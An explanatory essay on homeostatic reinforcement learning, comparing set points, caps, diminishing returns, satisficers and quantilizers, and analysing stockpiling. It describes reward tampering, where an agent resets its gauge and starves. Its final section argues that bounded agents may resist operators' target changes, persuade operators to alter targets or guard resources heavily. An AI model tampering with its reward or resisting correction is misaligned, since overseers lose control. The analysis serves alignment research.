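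### Agents that also have a job

The same arithmetic applies when a designer adds an open-ended task reward. Suppose a delivery robot has a set point for its battery and earns one point per parcel. It will stop charging when the battery is full, but it has no reason to stop delivering, because its drive doesn't include parcels.

If the task competes with the regulated quantity, the robot has to trade one against the other. Imagine that the robot also regulates its motor temperature, and that running the motor hotter lets it work faster. Each degree above the set point earns w extra points per step, and the drive is the squared deviation. With drive-reduction reward, the robot pays for y degrees of overshoot only once, when it warms up, and this costs y² points. It then collects wy points on every step, worth wy/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. The best overshoot is

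y = w/(2(1 − γ))

With w = 1, the best overshoot is 5 degrees at γ = 0.9 and 50 degrees at γ = 0.99. A robot that plans further ahead runs hotter because it is penalized only once for heating up and counts the benefit over a longer period. If the designer instead subtracts the drive at every step, the robot is penalized for as long as it stays hot, and the best overshoot is w/2, or half a degree, for either discount factor. Both rewards lead to the same best policy when an agent has only its drives to satisfy, so the problem is easy to overlook when someone adds a task later.

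Even with the safer reward, the overshoot grows in proportion to w, so a robot that can earn more task reward from heat will let its motor get hotter. A designer who wants a firm limit has to make the penalty rise more steeply than any task reward the robot could earn. If the penalty were proportional to the distance from the set point, the robot would keep the motor at the set point while w was below the penalty per degree and run it as hot as possible once w exceeded it.

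### Misjudged food and faulty gauges

An agent may keep consuming because it misjudges what it is taking in. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like it because they overestimate how much it will reduce their drive. Since the energy level doesn't rise, hunger doesn't fall, and an agent that never corrected its estimate would value each sip as much as the last and have no reason to stop.

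Duriez and colleagues simulated this kind of correction with lithium, which tastes like sodium to a rat but does nothing for a sodium deficit. Their agents compared the change they expected from a salty taste with the change that followed. When only lithium was available, depleted agents at first drank it on most trials. By the end of the simulation, the change they expected had fallen almost to zero, and they drank on only about a fifth of trials. That was about as often as agents offered potassium, which doesn't taste like sodium.

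When sodium and lithium were both available, the agents could not tell them apart. They came to value the taste at about half of what sodium was worth, needed more trials to fill up, and drank more in total. Duriez and colleagues offer these results as predictions that experiments on rats could test.

An agent can also misread its internal level. If its gauge always reads 3 units too low, the agent stops consuming when the level is 3 units too high. Keramati and Gutkin show that the bonus for tasty food is equivalent to this error, because an agent with the bonus eats as if it were T/(2K) units hungrier than it is.

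Overestimating or underestimating the deviation by a constant factor does not change the level at which consumption stops, because a deviation of zero is still sensed as zero. In their depression model, Uchida and colleagues multiplied the sensed deviation by different factors. Agents that underestimated their hunger ate less often and spent longer below the set point, while agents that overestimated it got more reward from each meal and returned to the set point faster.

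These differences arose because the agents chose partly at random. Multiplying every reward by the same number does not change the best policy, but it changes the gap between the values of eating and doing nothing. A weak signal makes this gap smaller, so the agent's choices become more random. If the agent also had a task reward, an understated need would count for less relative to that reward.

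A more serious failure is possible if the agent can change the gauge. Suppose the agent's level is 4, its set point is 10, and the designer computes the reward from the gauge reading. With a squared drive, the agent can earn 36 points either by finding 6 units of food or by setting the reading to 10. Tampering is better if it's quicker, and a reading fixed at 10 won't fall as the agent's stores run down. The agent then gets the highest return it can, but it stops eating and starves.

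An agent rewarded for the highest possible reading would push the gauge to its maximum. A homeostatic agent has no reason to go past its target of 10, and it gains nothing by turning the gauge down and up again. But the bounded target doesn't reduce the incentive to tamper in the first place.

In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (2017), Keramati, Durand and colleagues propose that cocaine acts through a similar weakness in animals. In their model, the drug directly raises an internal quantity that the brain regulates, probably the background level of dopamine in the striatum, a region involved in reward. A rat takes enough cocaine to bring this quantity to its set point, then takes more as the drug wears off. This fits the finding that when each dose is larger, rats take fewer infusions and their total intake changes little.

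*Addiction as a computational process gone awry* (2004) offers a different explanation, in which the drug adds to the reward prediction error itself. Learning normally reduces that error to zero as a reward becomes expected, but it can't cancel the part the drug adds, so the estimated value of taking the drug keeps rising with use. An engineered agent still has a point at which to stop if something artificially raises its regulated level, but a permanent error in its learning signal can keep adding value to an action that satisfies no need.

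### Set points that rise with use

In experiments that Keramati and colleagues simulated, rats with one hour of access to cocaine a day took a low, stable amount. Rats with six hours increased their intake over several days, until it was 200 per cent higher than the one-hour group's.

In the model, this happens because the set point moves. Each infusion raises it by a small amount that depends on the dose, and it falls back during time without the drug. The 23 hours after a one-hour session are enough for a full recovery, but the 18 hours after a six-hour session are not, so each day starts with a higher set point than the day before. Holding a higher level also takes more cocaine, because the body removes a roughly constant fraction of the drug in a given time.

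If recovery can cancel the rise in the set point after short sessions but not after long ones, escalation should begin at a critical session length. Experiments have found such a threshold, and in the simulation it was three hours. Keramati and colleagues predict that three-hour sessions would not cause escalation in new rats but would maintain it in rats that had already escalated. They also simulated cutting access from six hours a day to one hour a day or one hour a week. Intake fell faster with weekly access, as it does in rats, but five weeks of limited access did not fully reverse the rise in the set point.

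The model reproduces these results with a single set of parameter values, but nobody can observe its set point directly. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* describes a measurement that is more independent of the model. Experimenters tested how much electrical brain stimulation a rat needed to find it rewarding. In rats with six hours of access to cocaine, this threshold rose from session to session and did not return to normal in between. The rise came before the escalation in drug use and correlated strongly with it. Rats with one hour of access showed neither the rise nor the escalation. The slow rise suggests that some baseline in the brain had moved, although the threshold isn't the model's set point.

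A set point that rises with intake can greatly increase how much an agent consumes before it stops. Suppose an agent is 10 units below its set point, and every unit it takes in raises the set point by half a unit. Each unit then closes only half a unit of the gap, so the agent needs 20 units to reach its set point. If the set point rises by 0.9 units each time, the agent needs 100, and if it rises by a full unit, the agent never reaches it. Keramati and colleagues give their set point an upper limit, because biological quantities can't grow forever, and this limit guarantees that the agent can eventually be satisfied. A programmer who lets a set point adapt to experience would have to add such a limit deliberately.

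### Needs that cannot all be met

Even a fixed set point doesn't produce satiation if the agent can't reach it. Suppose an agent has a set point of 100 for its energy level, but its surroundings can only support a level of 60. It will eat everything it finds, and each meal will be rewarding. Its eating will look just like that of an agent with an open-ended objective, and an observer could tell them apart only by providing enough food to take the level past 100.

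The agent may also have two needs that it can't meet together. Seawater, for example, relieves a shortage of water but adds salt. Suppose an agent is 6 units short of water and has exactly the right amount of salt, and each sip adds one unit of both. If its drive is the sum of the squared deviations, the drive falls from 36 to 26 with the first sip, then to 20, then to 18. A fourth sip would raise it to 20 again. The agent therefore stops when it is 3 units short of water and has 3 units too much salt.

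Animals face a milder version of this conflict. In a test that Uchida and colleagues reproduced in their salt model, thirsty mice given both plain water and saltwater drank mostly plain water but also some saltwater. Thirst can make an otherwise unattractive drink worth taking, and an agent that has met one need may have to go past it to meet another.

Some conflicts are temporary. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of an infection, in which the body temporarily raises its temperature above normal to help fight the invader and return the immune system to its usual state. An agent that plans far enough ahead can accept a larger drive now if this leads to a smaller total drive later, so moving away from one set point doesn't necessarily mean that regulation has failed.

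The agent with only seawater has no such option. It has stopped drinking, but its drive is still 18, and it would gain from finding fresh water or a way to remove the salt. An experimenter who saw it refuse another sip of seawater might wrongly conclude that it was satisfied.

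## Set points compared with satisficing, caps and diminishing returns

A set point is one of several ways to discourage an agent from pursuing too much of something, and the alternatives treat excess differently. Suppose a user asks a software agent for 100 paperclips. If the agent earns a point for every clip, it will prefer a million to 100. The designer can change how the agent scores outcomes, using a set point, a cap or diminishing returns. The designer can instead change how the agent chooses between outcomes, by making it a satisficer or a quantilizer.

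With a set point of 100 clips, the score is minus the drive, which here is the squared distance from 100. The regulated quantity is now a stock outside the agent instead of in its body, but the formula is the same. A *cap* is a level above which more earns nothing extra. With a cap of 100, the agent gets one point per clip up to 100 and none after that. An objective has *diminishing returns* if every extra unit raises the score by less than the unit before. The base-10 logarithm is a common example, since it adds one point each time the number of clips grows tenfold. A *satisficer* accepts any option that reaches a threshold, here 100 clips.

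| Objective | 50 clips | 100 clips | 150 clips | 1,000,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 50 | 100 | 150 | 1,000,000 |
| Set point | −2,500 | 0 | −2,500 | about −1 trillion |
| Cap | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Diminishing returns | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 6.00 |
| Satisficer | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |

A *quantilizer* picks at random from the best fraction of the actions that people ordinarily take. Its choice depends on what those actions are, so it can't have its own row.

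### What happens above 100

Only the set point penalizes excess itself, which isn't always what the user wants. If a colleague drops 50 spare clips into the box, the agent can gain 2,500 points by throwing them away, whereas a capped agent would leave them there. A designer can soften the set point by using a range, such as no penalty between 95 and 150 clips, but the agent will still have a reason to get rid of any clips above the range.

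The objectives also lead to different behavior when clips become easier to make. Suppose each clip takes a small amount of effort, which the designer subtracts from the score as a penalty. Under the logarithm, a further clip adds about 0.434/n points when the agent has n, so the agent stops where this gain equals the penalty. With a penalty of 0.00434 points per clip, it stops at 100. If a better machine makes the penalty a thousand times smaller, it goes on to 100,000, and with no penalty it never stops. The agent with the set point stops at 100 in all three cases. The capped agent also stops at 100 as long as there is a penalty, but is indifferent between 100 and a million if there is none.

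That indifference disappears when the agent is unsure how many usable clips it will get. Suppose each clip has a 5 per cent chance of being defective, the agent can't inspect them, and only good clips count towards the score. The agent now has to maximise its expected score, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With the set point, the best order is 105 clips, and ordering 110 would raise the expected penalty from about 5 points to about 25. With the cap, an order of 110 leaves about a 2 per cent chance of falling short. An order of 120 reduces this to less than one in 500,000, but each additional clip still raises the expected score slightly. The capped agent will therefore order as many clips as it can if ordering them doesn't lower its score. If it loses a hundredth of a point for each clip ordered, it will stop at 111.

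Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, makes the same point with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The broomstick scores 1 if a cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. Even when the cauldron looks full, the broomstick can't be certain that it is, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. Another bucket makes success very slightly more likely, so the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

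### Changing how the agent chooses

Arbital calls the broomstick's score a "satisficing utility function", which is confusing because the broomstick still looks for the action with the highest expected score. A satisficer would accept any plan with an expected score of at least, say, 0.95, carry it out and do no more.

The idea of satisficing comes from the economist Herbert Simon. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, describe Simon's agent as searching for an option that meets an "aspiration level" instead of optimising. They find in their survey that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective when they are not.

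How much a satisficer overshoots depends on how it searches. If it looks at small orders first and takes the first acceptable one, it will order 100 clips. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) instead defines a satisficer as an agent that chooses uniformly at random among all the options that meet the threshold. That agent has a one-in-three chance of choosing a million clips from the four quantities in the table. Unlike a capped agent, a satisficer has no reason to keep increasing its order when it is uncertain, but it may still choose a very large one. If it requires a 95 per cent chance of getting 100 good clips, it will reject an order of 105, which has only a 57 per cent chance, but would accept either 110 or a million. Arbital acknowledges that flooding the workshop would also satisfy a broomstick of this kind.

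A designer can make a satisficer reject excess by applying its threshold to a set-point score. If the agent accepts any score of −25 or better, it will take between 95 and 105 clips and refuse a million. The set point penalizes excess, and satisficing adds some tolerance around the target.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the designer specifies a probability distribution over actions, for example how likely a person would be to take each one. The agent ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top few per cent, weighted by their probability in that distribution.

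For example, the designer might have a record of 1,000 orders placed by office workers who were asked for 100 clips. Of these, 800 were for 100 clips, 100 were for 50, 99 were for 150, and one, placed by mistake, was for a million. A quantilizer that scores larger orders higher and picks at random from the top tenth will choose among the 99 orders of 150 and the single order of a million. It therefore has a 1 per cent chance of ordering a million clips, ten times the rate among the office workers. It cannot order a billion, however highly that would score, because nobody in the record did.

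MIRI reports Taylor's proof that a quantilizer choosing from the top tenth of a distribution of actions does at most ten times the expected harm of imitating the distribution, and one choosing from the top hundredth does at most a hundred times. This limit is useful only if imitating the distribution is itself fairly safe, and it weakens when the agent chooses repeatedly. If some harm requires a particular action on each of two days, and the agent makes each action ten times as likely, the harm becomes a hundred times as likely. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

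The choice of score matters here too. If the same quantilizer ranks orders by their distance from 100, its top tenth contains only orders of exactly 100 clips. With a cap, the orders of 100, 150 and a million tie for first place, so the agent has a one-in-900 chance of ordering a million. (Neither choice rule by itself limits the means an agent uses, since Turner and Tadepalli extend their power-seeking result to satisficers and to quantilizers that treat all options as equally ordinary.)

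### Pihlakas's division between needs and business goals

Set points and diminishing returns can be useful in the same agent. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) uses both in a set of simple simulated worlds for testing AI systems. Pihlakas argues that set points suit final goals in biology, which have natural limits, while diminishing returns suit instrumental and business goals, which do not. In one of his worlds, the agent has to eat and drink while collecting gold and silver coins. It loses points if its food or water level falls below one threshold or rises above another, but collecting more coins always raises its score.

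With diminishing returns, the agent scores more by collecting both kinds of coin. If the score were the total number of coins, 19 gold and 1 silver would be worth as much as 10 of each. If the score is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the two numbers, 19 gold and 1 silver score about 1.28, while 10 of each score 2. Pihlakas compares this with people's general preference for moderate amounts of several things over a lot of one and little of another.

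Diminishing returns also limit how much hunger an agent will accept in exchange for money. Suppose the agent loses points equal to the square of its food deviation and gains points equal to the base-10 logarithm of its gold. Going from one coin to a million adds only 6 points, so the agent won't accept a deviation of more than about 2.4 units. If every coin were worth a point, it would accept a deviation of almost 1,000 units for the same gold. Pihlakas wants safety objectives to act as soft constraints in this way, so that an agent can trade away a little safety but larger deviations weigh more heavily. He also cites a stricter proposal by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, in which the agent brings its safety objectives up to a threshold before it considers performance.

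A company's cash reserve is harder to classify. Cash is an instrumental good, so it should have diminishing returns under Pihlakas's division. But a finance director may well set a target of, say, $100,000 and consider $50,000 too little and $200,000 too much.

If an agent manages a cash reserve with a set point of $100,000 and a customer unexpectedly pays an extra $50,000, the agent has a reason to get rid of the surplus, and wasting the money scores as well as investing it. An agent with diminishing returns and a charge for holding cash, such as the interest the company could have earned elsewhere, would also settle at a particular level. But it would value the windfall, and if its utility were logarithmic, it would double its reserve when the holding cost halved. A sensible finance director would behave more like the second agent, because the $100,000 target was a compromise between the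 risk of running out and the cost of idle money.

Pihlakas argues for set points because too much of a biological good harms the objective it was meant to serve. Too much water, for example, upsets the body's water balance. Too much cash doesn't make a company less able to pay its bills, so by this test the company's cash reserve belongs with diminishing returns, even though it has a written target.

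The test is less clear-cut than it looks, because energy in the body is also useful for other things, above all survival. A designer might also ignore the test if their main aim is to keep an agent's reserve from growing very large. If holding cash costs the agent almost nothing, diminishing returns will let the reserve do so, and the designer might prefer a set point despite some waste. Adding a separate reward for investing the surplus well would reduce the waste, but that reward could itself be open-ended.

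### Levels, rates and one-off tasks

A target of "100 paperclips" could mean keeping 100 in stock, making 100 a day, or making 100 once. The choice among these matters as much as the shape of the score. The table shows what an agent would do over a year under each reading if it starts with an empty box and hits its target exactly.

| Target | Made if nobody uses any | Left in the box | Made if the office uses 30 a day | Left in the box |
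|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in stock | 100 | 100 | 11,050 | 100 |
| 100 a day | 36,500 | 36,500 | 36,500 | 25,550 |
| 100 once | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A target for a *level* limits how much there is at any one time, but not how much passes through. If the office used a million clips a day, the agent would have to make a million a day to keep 100 in the box. Most set points in homeostatic reinforcement learning are targets for levels.

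A target rate limits how much the agent makes in each period, but not how much accumulates. The designer also has to decide what happens after a missed day. Suppose the target is 100 clips a day. If the agent scores each day separately, making 200 clips the next day is as bad as making none, so it won't catch up. If it compares its total output with 100 times the number of days, it will make the missing clips later.

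A level target doesn't guarantee a sustainable rate of consumption. An agent that needs three units of food a day to stay at its set point will exhaust a field that regrows only two. In another of Pihlakas's worlds, food grows back more slowly when little is left, and not at all once the agent has eaten everything. The agent there has no rate target. Its score rises with the food it eats, and any reason for restraint comes from the food it would lose later.

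A *one-off* target ends when the agent has made 100 clips. If someone then takes them away, an agent with a level target replaces them, while an agent with a one-off target does nothing, because it has still made 100. On Arbital, "task" refers only to goals that an agent can fully achieve within a limited space and time and with limited effort. Keeping 100 clips in stock forever isn't a task in this sense, even though the number is bounded, because the agent may have to work at it indefinitely. A designer who wants the work to end therefore has to specify a stopping condition as well as an amount.

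## Stockpiling by an agent whose needs are met

An agent whose needs are met can still gain by gathering food, because its return depends on its future drives as well as its present one. Stockpiling is a form of *anticipatory regulation*, which means acting in advance to prevent a deviation. Physiologists often call this allostasis.

### Leaving the set point on purpose

The rats that learned to warm themselves before an ethanol injection were regulating their temperature in this way. In that experiment (Mansfield and Cunningham, 1980), the rats overheated when the cue first came without the drug. After four sessions of the cue alone, the warming response had weakened, and the next injection cooled the rats more than the last one had.

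Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern in a simulation, averaging the results over 500 agents. On each trial an agent saw the cue and either started a warming response or did nothing. An hour later the program lowered the agent's temperature, whichever it had chosen. The value of each choice was the discounted sum of the changes in drive over the following 24 hours. Warming kept the agent closer to its set point over those 24 hours, so the agents gradually learned to choose it. When the cue came without ethanol, they overheated, as the rats had.

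Yoshida and colleagues describe a similar simulation in which a bell predicts cold. Before learning, the agent's temperature stayed below its set point. After learning, the agent shivered at the bell but not when no cold was coming, and its temperature settled around the set point. They also say that acting early is worthwhile only if the deviation it causes now is smaller than the deviation it removes later.

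Suppose a cue signals that an agent's body will cool by 2 degrees for one step. If the agent does nothing, its deviation from the set point is 0 now and 2 at the next step. If it first warms itself by 1 degree, its deviation is 1 at both steps. With a squared drive and a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted sum of drive is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 if the agent does nothing and 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 if it warms itself, so it warms itself. If the drive is the absolute deviation, the sums are 1.8 and 1.9, so the agent does nothing. Whether a homeostatic agent prepares can therefore depend on the exponent in its drive.

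Some theories of allostasis explain preparation differently, proposing that expected demand moves the set point and so creates a deviation for the body to correct. Hibernating animals may work this way, since *Hedonics Act in Unison with the Homeostatic System* describes a defended body weight that changes with the season. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the set point stays fixed, and the agent moves away from it because doing so lowers the discounted total of its drives.

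The two accounts also differ on which actions an animal can use to prepare. Keramati and Gutkin say theories of allostasis treat anticipatory behaviour as a reflex, such as shivering. Keramati and Gutkin predict that an animal could also learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. Gathering supplies is more like pressing the lever, because the agent has to learn an action that changes its surroundings.

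### From the body to a larder

An agent that prepares by storing food outside its body incurs a smaller penalty than one that prepares by warming up early, because storing food this way does not move it away from its set point.

An agent that uses one unit of energy per step and knows that food is about to disappear for ten steps can stockpile in its body or in a larder. If its drive is the squared distance from its set point and its body is its only store, it does best to start about 4 units above the set point with a discount factor of 0.9, or 4.9 units above with 0.99. It is then overfed for the first few steps and underfed for the rest. With a larder, it can set aside ten units, more than twice as much, and stay at its set point throughout by eating one per step.

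An agent has more trouble deciding how much to store when it doesn't know how long a shortage will last. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent will need its n-th stored unit with probability 0.5 to the power n, and that having the unit then saves it 100 points. The first unit is worth 50 points on average, the second 25, and so on. If the agent loses 1 point for each unit it stores, it keeps 6 units, because the sixth is worth about 1.56 points and the seventh only 0.78. If it loses 0.001 points per unit, it keeps 16. If it loses nothing, every further unit is still worth something, so no finite stock is enough.

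The incentive to keep stockpiling is very weak, though. Even an infinite stock would be worth only 100 points, and the first 16 units provide all but about 0.0015 points of that. An agent with other work to do would put almost anything ahead of the seventeenth unit. But an agent with its needs met and no other task has little else to gain, so even a tiny incentive could determine what it does.

Learning from experience also limits stockpiling in practice. The agent would need its seventeenth unit only about once in 131,000 cases, so it might never discover that the unit was useful. An agent that can calculate ahead avoids this problem. Yoshida and colleagues suggest giving an agent a model of its own body but not of its surroundings, since "we can all predict when we will be hungry". Such an agent could work out how long its stores would last even if it had never lived through a shortage.

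### What determines the size of the stock

In the example, halving the penalty for storing a unit adds only one unit to the stock, because long shortages are extremely unlikely. Suppose instead that the probability of needing the n-th unit is 1/(2n²). The first unit is as likely to be needed as before, but the probability falls more slowly after that, as it would if supplies occasionally failed for a very long time. With a penalty of 1 point per unit, the agent keeps 7 units, almost the same as before. With a penalty of 0.001 points, it keeps 223.

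Discounting reduces the stock, but storage that uses few resources can offset this. The last two columns of the table are for an agent that can gather only now and faces a possible shortage fifty steps away, with the original halving probabilities.

| Cost per unit | Halving probabilities | Rare long shortages | 50 steps away, discount factor 0.99 | 50 steps away, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
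| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 223 | 15 | 9 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gives the distant shortage very little weight, but it still stores 9 units when storage is nearly free.

The form of the reward also affects how much the agent stockpiles. Suppose a shortage raises the drive to 100 for five steps and the discount factor is 0.99. With drive-reduction reward, the agent loses 100 points when the shortage begins and gains about 95, after discounting, when it ends, for a net loss of about 4.9. If the designer instead subtracts the drive at every step, the agent loses about 490 points. With a storage penalty of 1 point per unit and the halving probabilities, the agent keeps 2 units under drive-reduction reward and 8 under the step-by-step penalty. This reverses part of the advice for the robot with a hot motor, where the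 step-by-step penalty was safer. Here, the agent keeps larger reserves because that penalty makes it more careful about its set point.

### Precautionary saving

In economics, *precautionary saving* is the extra amount people save because their future income is uncertain, compared with what they would save if they were sure of getting the same average income. They do this partly because they can't buy insurance against every loss. In one standard model, with quadratic utility, the precautionary motive disappears and only the average income matters.

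A homeostatic agent with a squared drive behaves in the same way if its body is the only store. Suppose it can eat extra before a possible shortage and is judged only on its deviation afterwards. In one case it will certainly lose 1 unit. In the other it has a 10 per cent chance of losing 10 units and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is also 1.

| Drive | Extra eaten for a certain loss of 1 | Extra eaten for a 10% chance of losing 10 |
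|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 0 |
| Distance^(4/3) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Distance² | 1 | 1 |
| Distance⁴ | 1 | 3.2 |

The agent with the squared drive prepares equally for both. Agents with flatter drives almost ignore the unlikely shortage, because they would probably end up overfed. An agent with a fourth-power drive stores more than three times the average loss, because a deficit of 10 units is far worse for it than a few units of excess.

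Even an agent with a squared drive regains the precautionary motive when it has a larder, because unused food outside the body causes no deviation. If storage carries no penalty, the agent sets aside 10 units against the 10 per cent risk, ten times as much as it would carry in its body. With a penalty of 1 point per stored unit, it sets aside 5.

The comparison with household saving is limited because most people can enjoy spending money they turn out not to need, whereas a purely homeostatic agent can use its stock only to prevent later deviations. If the agent estimates its risks realistically and storage takes some effort or resources, its stock should therefore stop growing.

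### Animals that hoard

An animal can eat a normal amount and still hoard much more food than usual. *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior* (Keen-Rhinehart, Ondek and Schneider, 2013) reviews experiments in which Siberian hamsters went without food. When food returned, they hoarded far more than usual but ate little or no more. Ghrelin, a hormone that stimulates hunger, had a similar effect. A dose that matched the level after a 48-hour fast caused a small initial rise in eating, then a large and lasting rise in hoarding.

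Eating and hoarding also depend on partly separate mechanisms. Neuropeptide Y, a signalling molecule in the brain, increases eating through one receptor and hoarding through another. Damage to the arcuate nucleus, a brain region involved in appetite, reduced the extra eating this molecule causes but not the extra hoarding. The mechanisms do overlap, because leptin, a hormone linked to the body's fat stores, reduces the hoarding that follows a fast. But an engineer who copied only the mechanism that stops a hamster from eating would have no reason to expect it to stop the hoarding too.

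How much hamsters hoard depends on more than the food available to them. *RFamide-related Peptide-3 and the Trade-off between Reproductive and Ingestive Behavior* describes an experiment in which females had unlimited food in cages at either 22°C or 5°C. The warm hamsters hoarded little. The cold ones had just as much food but were using more energy, and they hoarded a lot on three of the four days of their reproductive cycle, much like hamsters on restricted food.

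Birds that store food for winter often do it when food is abundant. *Seasonal changes in the hippocampal formation of hoarding and non-hoarding tits* found that willow tits hoarded most intensely in September, while their fat reserves peaked in November. This timing doesn't show that the birds plan ahead, although an agent that did would choose it. Coal tits even store nuts that taste bad, and *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* describes their hoarding as highly compulsive and automatic. Birds can evolve a rule to store whatever is at hand, without having to estimate their own risk of hunger.

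Learning can also produce useful storage without foresight. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, simulated jays that had a separate hunger level for each type of food, a memory of what they had hidden where, and an adjustable tendency to store food in each place. A bird's tendency to use a place rose when it recovered fresh food there and fell when it found the food rotten or missing. This was enough to explain the results of 28 experiments, including some that researchers had taken as evidence of planning. In one of these, the experimenters repeatedly moved the birds' food from one tray to another, and the birds later preferred to store food in the tray where they had found it.

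Hunger levels in this model influence what a bird does, but the bird isn't rewarded for reducing a drive. Brea and colleagues note that storing food may not depend on hunger at all, since wild jays do most of their storing when food is plentiful. They tested a version in which each stored item temporarily lowers the urge to store more, whatever the bird has eaten. This version fitted one experiment better than the hunger-based version did, and two experiments worse.

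### Experiments that have not been done

No published study appears to have tested whether a drive-reduction agent hoards food when it has somewhere to store it. The agents in this literature mostly forage and eat. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, for example, describes an agent that looks for two resources while coping with muscle fatigue and lack of sleep.

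Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal that eats a ball of food as soon as it gets close enough. It can't carry or save food, so its only reserves are in its body. Starting from its set point, it can survive without a given nutrient for about 6,700 steps, or five and a half minutes of simulated time. Researchers could add a carrying action and a container, interrupt the food supply at random, and vary how difficult storage is. If the reasoning above is right, the stock should grow as storage becomes easier or shortages become longer. Until someone tries this, the case for stockpiling by homeostatic agents rests on arithmetic and on animals in which evolution has directly shaped hoarding.

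### Ways to limit a stock

A designer can give the larder its own set point of, say, 10 units, so that the agent loses reward by storing more. The agent is then unprepared for a shortage that would take more than 10 units to cover. The set point also gives the agent a need to fill the larder. If the larder holds 4 units, the agent gains reward by adding more even when a shortage is very unlikely, so it has a reason to take food that others need now. The designer can avoid this by penalising only the excess above 10. Either version restricts only what the designer measures, so an agent with a full larder could still fence off the field where the food grows, or save money to buy food later.

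A charge for each unit stored lets the agent weigh the risk itself, but it reduces protection against shortages. At 1 point per unit, the agent accepts a 1 in 128 chance of needing a seventh unit that it doesn't have. The charge also gives the agent a reason to find ways of storing units that incur a smaller charge. A charge that rises with the size of the stock helps most when long shortages are possible. With the probabilities that led to a stock of 223, a charge of 0.001 times n for the n-th unit reduces the stock to 36.

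Assured supply reduces the need for a stock, much as insurance reduces precautionary saving. If the operator makes every shortage in the halving example a thousand times less likely, an agent penalized 0.001 per stored unit keeps 6 units instead of 16. But someone has to pay for the reliable supply, and the agent will be badly prepared if it ever fails. The agent will also keep less only if its estimate of the risk falls. A long run without shortages is only limited evidence that none will come, and if storage carries no penalty, any remaining doubt justifies another unit. Assured supply may not stop hoarding, since the cold hamsters hoarded beside unlimited food.

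A low discount factor makes the agent give less weight to distant shortages, but it weakens every other kind of foresight too, so the agent would have trouble learning to make a long journey to food. A fixed end date limits stockpiling more firmly. If the agent uses one unit per step and its task ends in 100 steps, it can never need more than 100 units, even if storage carries no penalty. But it will leave nothing for whoever continues the work unless the designer rewards it for leaving supplies.

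The designer could also give the agent no store except its body or battery. Overfilling then carries its own penalty, but the agent has to endure shortages that a small external store would have prevented, and it may prepare for them in other ways. According to *The Individual Division of Food Hoarding in Autumn Brandt's Voles (Lasiopodomys brandtii)*, animals that don't hoard may migrate, live off body fat, slow their metabolism or steal from the stores of others.

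## Whether a bounded goal limits the means, and what it implies for shutdown

A limit on an agent's stock restricts only one of the ways it could prepare for trouble. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas (2025) makes the broader argument that an agent with several bounded needs will be moderate in its methods as well as its consumption, and will let people interrupt it.

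### From bounded needs to interruptibility

The argument starts from the premise behind Pihlakas's case for set points, that too much of a good thing harms the objective it was meant to serve. He considers avoiding excess a stricter requirement than "mild optimisation", a loose name for methods that keep an agent from pursuing a goal too hard.

His next premise is that the agent has to meet several needs together. Eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink. He suggests scoring the agent by minus the weighted sum of its squared deviations, which directs its effort to the largest deviation. If an agent is 4 units short of water and 1 unit short of food, with both weights set to 1, a unit of water raises the score by 7 and a unit of food raises it by 1.

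Pihlakas says that once all its needs are met, the agent will stay idle instead of searching for further improvements. He concludes that less is at stake in anything it does, so even an agent that badly harms one person is unlikely to harm whole countries.

Pihlakas addresses interruption last, proposing that the agent assume people may change its set points, which makes very long plans pointless. An agent that has reached its targets also has no strong reason to keep people from giving it new ones. He would add goals such as being agreeable and not harming the operators, and let the agent object honestly to an instruction.

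Having several needs encourages moderation only when the needs compete for the agent's effort. Money, electricity and security help with nearly all needs, so an agent with more needs can have more reason to acquire them. Suppose an agent would lose 100 points for a shortage in any one need, and a cash reserve removes a 1 per cent chance of a shortage in each. The reserve is worth 1 point to an agent with one need and 5 points to an agent with five. Pihlakas accepts that such instrumental goals may remain unbounded, with diminishing returns.

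The claim about low stakes is true of gains but not of losses. Suppose an agent has to keep 100 paperclips in a box, and its penalty at each step is the square of the difference between 100 and the number of clips. If a thief empties the box and the agent refills it by the next step, the agent loses 10,000 points. With a one-in-a-million chance of theft at each step, complete protection is worth 0.01 points per step, or 1 point in total at a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that has 100 clips and scores one point per clip would lose only 100 points in the same theft. If both agents lose the same number of points per unit of effort, the bounded one will put up to a hundred times as much effort into guarding the box.

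Having a set point doesn't make an agent tolerate new targets either. Suppose the operator wants to raise the target from 100 clips to 150. An agent that judges the future by its old target expects to lose 2,500 points at every step after the change, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change. An agent that judges each step by the target in force at that step loses points only until it has made the extra clips, but it would gain by persuading the operator to set the target to the number of clips already in the box. Pihlakas lists both resisting target changes and causing them as problems, and says the details of a solution still need work and testing.

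### Making a met target more certain

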